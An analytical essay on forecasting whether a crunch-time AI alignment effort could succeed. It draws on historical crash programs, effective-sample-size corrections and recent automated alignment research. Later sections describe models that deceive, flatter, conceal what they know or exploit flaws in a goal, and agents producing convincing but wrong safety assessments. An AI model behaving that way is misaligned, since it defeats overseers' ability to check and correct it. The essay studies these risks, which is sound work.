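In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask how to tell when artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people at every cognitive task) is close enough for a Manhattan-style effort to complete it. They use "surface area" to mean how easily people can divide a problem and work on the parts at the same time. If the US government had spent 40 percent of national income on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By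 1942, physicists had a list of separate problems, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, that engineers could work on in parallel.

Levin and Maas propose six signs that a problem is ready:

- researchers can list sub-problems that would together solve the whole;
- they know roughly how much progress a given amount of resources buys;
- progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights;
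- each bottleneck has several possible ways around it;
- tests give quick answers;
- insiders behave as if success were near, for example by suddenly seeking far more money.

Sponsors can misread such signs. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative to pursue what people would now call artificial general intelligence. Levin and Maas think the agency misjudged how ready the problem was, but they mention this only in a footnote. In the main text, they argue that AI will probably reach a stage where large-scale engineering can finish the job, because such engineering finished the job for the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, the human genome, a gravitational-wave observatory and a particle collider. All five projects succeeded, so the argument relies on cases selected by outcome. The six signs are a sensible way to describe a problem, but nobody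 has tested whether they predict success.

Levin and Maas wrote about building AI, but most of their signs apply equally well to making it safe. The table adapts them and adds two features, the length of the window and the chance of a second attempt.

| Feature | What to look up for each past case | Likely answer for crunch-time safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Window length | How long did the sponsors expect to have? | Months |
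| Basic science | Did researchers already know a method that should work? | Disputed |
| Speed of testing | How soon could they tell whether an attempt had worked? | Fast for some tests, slow or unsafe for others |
| Parallel tracks | How many separate approaches ran at once? | Possibly many, if AI systems do the work |
| Resources | What staff and money did the sponsors commit at the start? | Uncertain, since companies may not redirect their AI labor |
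| Second attempts | Could the team try again after a failure? | Perhaps not |

Whether a program could try again after a failure may matter most in weighting the cases. Los Alamos abandoned its first plutonium bomb design and still finished before the war ended. Researchers whose safety method fails on a system too powerful to control might not get another try, so programs that could recover from repeated failures are a poorer match for AI safety.

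A forecaster who records only whether each program succeeded within twelve months has already accounted for most of the effect of window length. Also giving long programs a much lower weight would partly count the same difference twice.

The forecaster also has to choose how to combine the scores, and should do so before scoring any cases. Suppose a case matches crunch time perfectly on five features (a score of 1 each) and very poorly on the sixth (0.1). Averaging gives a weight of 0.85, while multiplying gives 0.1. Averaging makes sense if strength on one feature can make up for weakness on another, and multiplying makes sense if a single mismatch is enough to ruin the comparison.

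### Five cases with illustrative weights

The weights in this example only show how the arithmetic works, and another forecaster could defend quite different ones. An effort counts as a success if it delivered its main result before the emergency ended.

| Case | Success? | Weight | Main reason for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | 0.2 | Years of work, much of it building factories |
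| Penicillin fermentation | Yes | 0.5 | The drug existed, and the task was to make more of it |
| Penicillin synthesis | No | 0.8 | A research problem that nobody knew how to solve |
| Iraq's crash program of 1990–91 | No | 0.6 | A deadline only months away |
| Operation Warp Speed | Yes | 0.3 | A short deadline, but well-developed vaccine platforms |

Three of the five cases succeeded, an unweighted rate of 60 percent. The weights of the successes sum to 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.0, and the weights of all five cases sum to 2.4. The weighted rate is therefore 1.0/2.4, or 42 percent.

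The high weight for synthesis reflects a belief that safety researchers, like the penicillin chemists, do not yet know what would work. Someone who thinks researchers already have promising methods that mostly need scaling up would consider fermentation the closer match. Swapping the two penicillin weights raises the rate by 12 points, to 1.3/2.4, or 54 percent. That difference comes entirely from a disagreement about the state of safety research, which further study of penicillin could not settle.

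Unequal weights also make an estimate less precise. If outcomes are independent and equally variable, with variance v, the average of n equally weighted cases has a variance of v/n. A weighted average has a variance of v × sum(w²)/(sum w)². Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information:

effective sample size = (sum w)² / sum(w²)

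For the five cases, this is 5.76/1.38, or about 4.2. If one case had a weight of 1 and the other four had 0.1 each, it would be only 1.9, because a single program would have most of the total weight.

With 4.2 effective cases, the standard error of the 42 percent estimate is about 24 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between 42 and 54 or between 42 and 60. Five cases are too few to establish the answer, though they can show how the weights change it.

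The formula comes from survey research. Kalton, Brick and Lê's *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* describes a country where 80 percent of the people live in one region and 20 percent in another. If a survey samples 1,000 households in each region, the larger region's households need four times the weight to produce a national figure. The 2,000 households then give only as much precision as 1,471 equally weighted ones.

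The formula is badly wrong for some surveys. In *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, Zipf and Valliant (2025) took a sample of 50 mental health organizations in which those with more beds were more likely to be chosen. The formula gave an effective sample size of about 8, while a method that accounted for the strong link between beds and spending gave about 70. Similarity weights reflect judgments of relevance rather than how a survey drew its sample, so the 4.2 is only a rough guide. The 4.2 also doesn't measure whether the cases are relevant, since five irrelevant programs with equal weights would have an effective sample size of five.

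### Choosing weights without the outcomes in view

A forecaster who knows how the cases turned out can reach almost any conclusion with weights that each look reasonable. Suppose every weight in the example must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Giving the successes 0.2 and the failures 0.8 produces a success rate of 27 percent, and reversing the weights produces 86 percent.

Gilboa and colleagues would estimate the weights from the data rather than let the forecaster choose them. A computer tries different levels of importance for each feature, predicts each past case from the others, and keeps the levels that give the smallest errors. This could work for a hospital with many records, but for crash programs it would mean estimating the importance of six features from five cases, so the best fit would mean very little. Gilboa and colleagues also concede that learning the weights from the cases violates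 the condition about combining sets of cases that their formula depends on.

The practical alternative is to score the cases without knowing their outcomes. One person describes each program's first months, using documents from the time and leaving out names and results. Two or more others score the descriptions separately and record their scores before anyone calculates a rate. Disguise will not work for the most famous cases, such as the Manhattan Project, because the scorers will recognize them. For those, narrow factual questions, such as how many groups were at work after six months, leave less room for hindsight than a single rating of overall similarity.

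Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested a method that separates some of these roles. Experts listed past situations similar to the new one, rated how similar each was, and matched their outcomes to the possible outcomes of the new situation. An administrator then derived the forecast. In eight conflicts, 46 percent of these forecasts were right, compared with 32 percent for experts without the method. Accuracy rose to 60 percent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together did not help, which is a reason to have people score separately. But the experts knew how their analogies had ended, so the test does not show how much hindsight affected the ratings.

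Two business studies also support using more cases and weighting them. In Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, a reference class gave better results for private-equity investments than a few familiar analogies. For film revenues, forecasts that weighted past films by similarity beat regression models. But there are far more deals and films than crash programs, so the gains may not carry over.

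A quick check is to drop each case in turn and recalculate. In the five-case example, the rate falls to 26 percent without fermentation and rises to 63 percent without synthesis. A forecaster should publish that range next to the 42 percent figure so readers can see how much it depends on any single case.

### Related cases

The two penicillin tracks had the same sponsors, the same war and some of the same companies behind them, so they carry less information than two unrelated programs would. Survey statisticians handle this with another formula. If cases come in groups of m, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a group are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of

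1 + ρ(m − 1)

Suppose someone counted Warp Speed's six vaccine candidates as six cases, and the correlation between their outcomes, ρ, were 0.5. The design effect would be 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.5 = 3.5, so the six candidates would count as only 1.7 independent cases. The 0.5 is a guess, but even a low ρ matters when a group is large.

The remedy is to give related cases one shared weight. Halving both penicillin weights barely changes the rate, which becomes 43 percent. The basic formula then gives a slightly higher effective sample size, 4.3, because the weights are more equal and the formula still treats all five cases as independent. Treating the pair as a single unit gives a more realistic 3.4.

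The five-case example has a worse problem, because it mixes two tracks with three whole programs. If wartime penicillin counts as one successful program with a weight of 0.65, the average of its two tracks' weights, the rate rises to 66 percent. Choosing between tracks and programs therefore matters more here than swapping the weights did, and a forecaster should choose before scoring any cases.

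Cases can also be related in a way that no similarity weight can express. *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (Radoc, Sugden and Turocy, 2018) points out that under case-based decision theory, a success elsewhere can raise an option's score or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Yet the success of fermentation reduced the chances of synthesis by weakening the reasons to fund it.

Radoc and colleagues tested whether people ignore such links. Participants saw results from two lotteries and then valued one of them, knowing whether the payoffs were independent, tended to move together, or tended to move in opposite directions. The researchers found no sign that people ignored the link in the way the theory suggests. But when the payoffs moved in opposite directions, participants' valuations did not fit correct reasoning about probability, even though their stated judgments of their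 chances did. A forecaster who knows that two cases are linked should therefore state the link and adjust for it separately, because the weighted formula does not account for it.

### Missing failures and small samples

Similarity weights don't correct for failures that never made the list. To correct for them, the forecaster divides each case's weight by the chance that a case of its kind would make the list, just as with an unweighted list.

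If failures were half as likely as successes to be listed, which is about the ratio for the antidepressant trials, each failure in the example would count double, and the success rate would fall from 42 percent to 1.0/3.8, or 26 percent. If failures were one-ninth as likely to be listed, the rate would fall to 7 percent. The correction also lowers precision. Doubling the weight of failures gives an effective sample size of about 3.3. Where the list is nearly complete, as with national nuclear projects, the correction is unnecessary and would make success look too rare.

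A separate problem is that extreme results are common in small samples. Billot and colleagues warn that their formula may be unreasonable when there are very few cases. After a single success, it gives every new case a 100 percent chance. The usual remedy is to pull the estimate toward the average of a wider class:

adjusted rate = (n × r + k × m) / (n + k)

Here r is the weighted rate, n is its effective sample size, m is the average rate in the wider class, and k is the number of cases that average counts as. If r is 42 percent, n is 4.2, m is assumed to be 30 percent and k is set to 4, the adjusted rate is 36 percent. The wider class must include its own failures, or the adjustment will reintroduce survivorship bias.

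A simpler version adds half a success and half a failure to the count. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) uses it to estimate the chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction, given that none has so far. For the 17 nuclear projects, none of which produced a bomb within a year, it gives a rate of 2.8 percent instead of zero. For one success in one attempt, it gives 75 percent instead of 100. When an event has never happened, the estimate depends largely on the added half success, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges for extinction.

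### When each side picks its own class

People who disagree about a forecast can each choose a reference class that supports their view, a habit called "reference-class tennis". The online dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* makes fun of this by having Plato argue that since waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, life and death must produce each other too. When his companion objects that these are different things, Plato accuses him of inventing differences to avoid an obvious generalization. Data about past cases cannot make a bad comparison valid, so a forecaster has to allow arguments about which cases belong in the reference class.

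Freitas-Groff thinks the "reference class tennis" objection is informative but not fatal, because some reference classes are more plausible than others and the spread of results is itself useful. He collected several reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years.

| Reference class | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |
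| Current AI systems | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | Almost 0 to 59% |
| Threatening inventions of the past | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Newly capable species, by their effect on other species | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |

Freitas-Groff gave classes equal weight by default, less if they largely repeated each other, and more if he found the comparison with AI especially convincing. The species class got the most weight and also has the highest average. A reader who rejects the comparison between AI and a new species can see this and recalculate with other weights, as he invites people to do.

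The method of averaging affects the result even more than the weights do. An ordinary weighted average across the classes is about 4 percent, while a geometric average, which gives very small values much more influence, is about 0.03 percent.

Even within one class, the same extinctions can give very different rates depending on the denominator. Half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out shortly after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff also calculates the average across all eight great ape species, assuming the others caused no extinctions, which lowers the rate to 6 percent. Counting all 450 primate species lowers it to 0.1 percent.

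His numbers are about extinction, so they aren't direct evidence of whether crash programs succeed, but a forecaster could use the same format. It would list national weapons projects, emergency drug programs and individual research tracks separately, each with its own success rate, effective sample size and reasons for and against the comparison. The forecaster should fix the list of classes before anyone calculates the rates, and report the result for any class proposed later on a separate line, outside the average.

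## Making an estimate for a months-long AI safety period

"Will researchers solve alignment in a year?" is a poor question to forecast, because people would disagree about the answer even after the year was over. A forecaster can replace it with three tasks, each with a test that someone writes down in advance. Suppose a leading AI company has clearly begun to accelerate its own research, has moved a large share of its AI labor to safety, and has twelve months before its systems become too powerful to correct. The tasks are:

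- Extension: take a training method that already reduces a particular failure in current models, such as deception, and get the same reduction on standard tests of the company's next model, without damaging its other abilities.
- Discovery: find a method for a failure that no current method handles, such as a model concealing what it knows. The test is whether the method exposes the concealment in models that researchers have deliberately trained to hide things.
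- Demonstration: convince reviewers, chosen at the start, that the more capable system will behave as well in real use as it does on the tests. The estimate for this task is the chance of convincing them in time if the methods really do work.

### Extending a method that already works

The closest cases are wartime penicillin fermentation and the COVID-19 vaccines, because both started from something that had already worked on a smaller scale or against another target. Two of Warp Speed's six vaccines had US authorization within twelve months of January 2020. The abandoned Merck/IAVI vaccine counts as a failure, and so does fermentation, because almost a year after Florey and Heatley reached the United States there was only enough penicillin for about ten patients. That makes two successes in eight attempts, or 25 percent.

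Starting the vaccines' window in May 2020 counts Janssen's vaccine as a success and raises the success rate to 38 percent. Leaving out the Merck/IAVI failure would raise it only to 29 percent, so the start date matters more here. As a rough check, three of the nine results from the British RECOVERY trial of existing treatments were positive, though that count has no twelve-month limit.

An estimate of 30 percent, with a range of 20 to 50 percent, seems reasonable, though both the estimate and the range are judgments. The range is wide because seven of the eight cases are vaccines against one disease.

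### Finding a method that nobody has yet

Four cases began with an important technical problem that nobody had solved.

| Case | Start | Success within 12 months? | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implosion bomb at Los Alamos | July 1944 | Yes, barely | Tested July 1945 |
| American reactor | October 1939 | No | Worked after 37 months |
| German reactor | September 1939 | No | Never worked |
| Penicillin synthesis | November 1943 | No | First planned synthesis in 1957 |

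One of the four programs succeeded, a rate of 25 percent, but all four are well documented, and obscure failures are probably missing. If we judge a failure to be a third as likely as a success to make such a list, the three failures represent nine, and the rate falls to 10 percent. If failures are a ninth as likely, the three represent 27, and the rate falls to about 4 percent. A reasonable estimate is therefore 10 percent, with a range of 4 to 25 percent.

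The start date of a single case matters even more. If the count includes the bomb design work that Los Alamos did before it reorganized around implosion, the bomb took 27 months and none of the four cases succeeded within a year. The low end of the range would then be more believable than the middle.

A loose definition of success would raise the estimate. Only eleven weeks after Bush began organizing the main contracts, Merck's chemists reported a synthetic product that weakly killed bacteria. Counting that as a success would double the raw rate to 50 percent, although nobody turned the result into a practical process. A safety team's promising first paper could mislead a forecaster in the same way.

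### Showing that it works

The COVID-19 treatment trials are a useful comparison for demonstration because many teams tried to get a trustworthy answer quickly. Hutchinson and colleagues judged as informative 29.9 percent of the trials they could fully assess. Among those with an industry sponsor, the share was 52 percent. By the FDA's test, only about 5 percent of trial arms were randomized and large enough.

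These figures need little correction for missing failures, because researchers registered the trials before they knew the results. Most of the uncertainty is about what counts as a good test. An estimate of 30 percent, with a range of 5 to 50 percent, is again a judgment. It may be too high, because researchers testing a model that conceals its aims may have no outcome they can count the way doctors count deaths.

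### When all three tasks must succeed

A company might need all three. Extension would help make its AI researchers trustworthy enough to use, discovery would deal with failures that current methods miss, and demonstration would tell the company whether it was safe to continue. If the tasks are independent, their chances multiply:

0.30 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.009, or about 1 percent

| Task | Historical count | Estimate (judgment) | Range (judgment) |
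|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | 2 of 8 | 30% | 20–50% |
| Discovery | 1 of 4 | 10% | 4–25% |
| Demonstration | 29.9% of trials | 30% | 5–50% |
| All three | None | 0.9% | 0.04–6% |

The bottom row multiplies all the low values together and all the high values together, so the true answer is unlikely to be near either end. Treating the tasks as independent is also a judgment. A talented team or a cooperative kind of AI system would make all three tasks easier, which would raise the combined chance. But the combined chance cannot exceed the chance of the hardest task, which is 10 percent here.

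Changing one input at a time shows which choice matters most.

| Change | Chance that all required tasks succeed |
|---|---|
| Extension at 20% or 50% | 0.6% or 1.5% |
| Discovery at 4% or 25% | 0.4% or 2.3% |
| Demonstration at 5% or 50% | 0.15% or 1.5% |
| No new method needed | 9% |

Dropping the discovery task raises the estimate tenfold, more than any other change in the table. Two people could agree on every historical case and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten because they disagree about whether existing safety methods are nearly sufficient.

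### OpenAI's Superalignment team

The estimate so far assumes that the company actually commits its resources. The closest case from AI safety suggests this is a large assumption.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, led by cofounder Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a huge scale. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the four years. It also defined success unusually well, since a solution had to include evidence that would convince the machine learning and safety community.

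*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing six people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI never provided the promised computing power. Executives repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, even though its total use was far below the promised share. One of the six said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20 percent, which could have meant equal amounts each year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

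The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about whether the trouble began before or after Sutskever joined the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team about ten months after announcing it and reassigned the remaining 25 or so people.

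The team did produce research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. Work on related problems also continued. OpenAI kept doing its own alignment research and later gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute created to fund independent research. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever founded a competing lab in 2024. Researchers at Anthropic later worked on how weak models could supervise strong ones.

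The team counts as an attempt from July 2023 under the rule based on a formal decision. It had leaders, staff, a stated result and a deadline. A rule requiring 1,000 people would exclude it, as would one requiring that the promised resources arrive. Both would remove a failure because the sponsor did not follow through, just as a rule about size removes the German uranium project.

The case should be recorded as "no success in ten months, then cancelled". No single successor took over the team, the goal and the promised computing power together, so this counts as a cancellation even if the work continued under other names and even though the original deadline, July 2027, has not passed. The December 2023 paper fell far short of the announced goal, so it does not make the case a success.

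One cancelled program is very weak evidence about whether alignment is solvable, particularly since this one never received the resources it was promised. It is more useful for estimating whether a company will keep such a promise. With no successes in one attempt, adding half a success and half a failure gives a 25 percent chance that it will. Multiplying the 0.9 percent by that gives about 0.2 percent. The 25 percent is little better than a guess, and a company that saw the danger approaching might behave differently. It would probably also face stronger pressure from competitors.

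### How much AI labor could speed things up

All these figures assume that a month of crunch time is worth about a month of past effort, an assumption many people reject. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra explains that both sides of the wider debate about AI and growth rely on history. People who expect modest change point to 150 years of roughly 2 percent economic growth, through electricity, television and computers, while those who expect explosive growth point to 10,000 years over which growth sped up.

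*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. At ten times the historical speed, the first atomic test would have come around 200 days after the discovery of fission. The essay predicts the largest speedups in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive.

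That qualification matters a great deal to the estimate. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times faster, the whole program runs 3.6 times faster, and twelve months equal about 43 months of past effort. If AI speeds up only 60 percent of the work by that much, twelve months equal about 26 months. The American reactor took 37 months, so it counts as a success in the first case and a failure in the second. If 20 percent of the work stays at its old pace, the program cannot run more than five times faster, however fast the AI is.

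With 43 months, five of the eight extension cases succeed, and the success rate for discovery rises to 25 percent after the same correction for missing failures. If the rate for demonstration stays at 30 percent, the chance that extension, discovery and demonstration all succeed is about 5 percent. The shares of work that AI could accelerate are invented, and nobody has measured them for safety research.

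AI labor could also help by trying many approaches at once. Five independent approaches, each with a 10 percent chance of working, would give a 41 percent chance that at least one worked. But Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) found that copies of its model Claude quickly settled on similar ideas unless each had a different starting point. Five hundred copies pursuing the same idea may count as only one approach in this calculation.

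The same study is some of the best evidence for the fast view. Two human researchers spent seven days on methods for training a strong model with feedback from a weak one, and recovered 23 percent of the performance lost to the weak feedback. Nine copies of Claude then raised this to 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so the result does not show that such methods fail at scale.

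In a later study, the results carried over better to larger models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known problems, including deception and flattery, and up to 48 hours for each. The agents found training methods that reduced all ten, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The best methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150.

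The fixes were partial. In the earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), the best methods closed between 26 percent (for flattery) and 96 percent (for exploiting flaws in a goal) of the gap to a perfect score. The agents also worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, a slightly less capable model closed 65 percent of that version's safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training.

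This evidence resembles crunch time much more closely than the vaccine evidence does, and a forecaster could reasonably judge that it raises the chance of extension from 30 to 80 percent. The combined estimate then rises only from 0.9 to 2.4 percent. Faster progress on known failures raises the overall chance only slightly if discovery and demonstration remain hard.

### Doubts about checking the work

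*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even without trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research requires judgments that people make unreliably and cannot easily check, such as how far a test on a small model applies to a much more powerful one. Training the agents to win human approval would concentrate their errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

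Adding more studies may not help much, because agents that share the same training and data may make the same mistakes. A hundred papers that agree could then contain little more evidence than one. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose an error. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment lacks this safeguard, because an error might be discovered only after a dangerous system was in use.

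Suppose 10 of 100 proposed methods work, and the tests pass nine of those ten but also pass 18 of the 90 that don't work. Of the 27 methods that pass, two-thirds don't work. A company that treated every pass as a success would be much less safe than it believed. An estimate for the demonstration stage therefore needs to include false passes as well as the chance of finishing on time.

Chen and colleagues largely accept this limit. They chose failures with existing benchmarks so that they could use pre-specified tests to judge whether a fix worked. Anthropic's researchers likewise expect the bottleneck to move from proposing ideas to designing tests. Chen and colleagues add that more serious failures might appear only during days of independent work by an AI system. An agent that can try hundreds of fixes when each takes 30 minutes could try far fewer for failures that take days to appear.

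The doubters have a strong case against applying a single speed-up to the whole program, but a weaker one against using AI labor for extension, where the results are already good.

### Buying more time

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, dismisses the idea of solving alignment in three months. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he asks, "When in history has it?" but names no cases. Some hard results, such as the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, have come quickly, so judging his argument requires a count of attempts, as does judging the optimists' examples.

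His more detailed argument is that a capable AI system might conceal a problem until it was too late, and that developers might have to stop and restart training several times on the way to superintelligence. He doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but thinks a few years might be enough with trustworthy AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed.

The AI Futures Project therefore wants to lengthen the safety period. In Plan A, the scenario in its *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and make AI research public, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

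Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, go further and favor an international halt until researchers can justify confidence that resuming is safe, which they think could take decades. Cotra sees using AI labor for safety as compatible with a pause.

The historical cases suggest that more time would help. None of the 17 national nuclear projects succeeded within one year, but seven did within ten. If the safety program had ten years at the historical pace, the extension and discovery rates would be 63 and 25 percent. These are about the same as the rates at 43 months, because none of these cases succeeded between 43 months and ten years. Raising the demonstration estimate to 50 percent, which is a judgment, would bring the combined estimate to about 8 percent. AI labor could raise it further.

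Plan A gives only a 5 to 20 percent chance that it, or something like it, will happen, according to Rodriguez and Cox. A forecaster who puts that chance at 10 percent, and the chance of success at 8 percent if the plan happens and 0.9 percent if it does not, would get an overall success rate of 1.6 percent. Publishing the two success rates separately is more useful, because the average hides how much success depends on whether governments act.

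### Checking someone else's estimate

Most errors in such an estimate leave visible signs, so a reader can look for them without repeating the research. The first two rows are the quickest to check.

| Error | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| Vague target | No result could prove the forecast wrong, as with "make major progress on alignment" |
| Missing failures | The cases are all successes or all famous, and the author does not explain how the search was done |
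| Hindsight about membership | A failed program is missing because it was "never serious", with no written rule that also applies to successes |
| Convenient start | The clock starts at an announcement or reorganization, after years of relevant work |
| Moved goal | A promising paper or useful by-product counts as success in place of the announced result |
| Durations from successes only | The author gives an average time to success but not the share of all attempts that had succeeded by that time |
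| Lost cancellations | More programs start than have a recorded ending |
| Mixed units | The same count includes whole programs and single approaches |
| Weights that fit the answer | The author gives no reasons for the weights and does not show the result with equal weights |
| Dependence on one case | The author never shows what happens when each case is left out |
| Missing steps | One probability covers a plan that needs several things to go right, including a company keeping its promises |
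| Uniform speed-up | The author divides every past duration by the same number, including time for tests and decisions |
| False passes | The estimate treats passing a test as proof of safety |
| Hidden judgment | Guesses and historical counts appear together with no labels or ranges |
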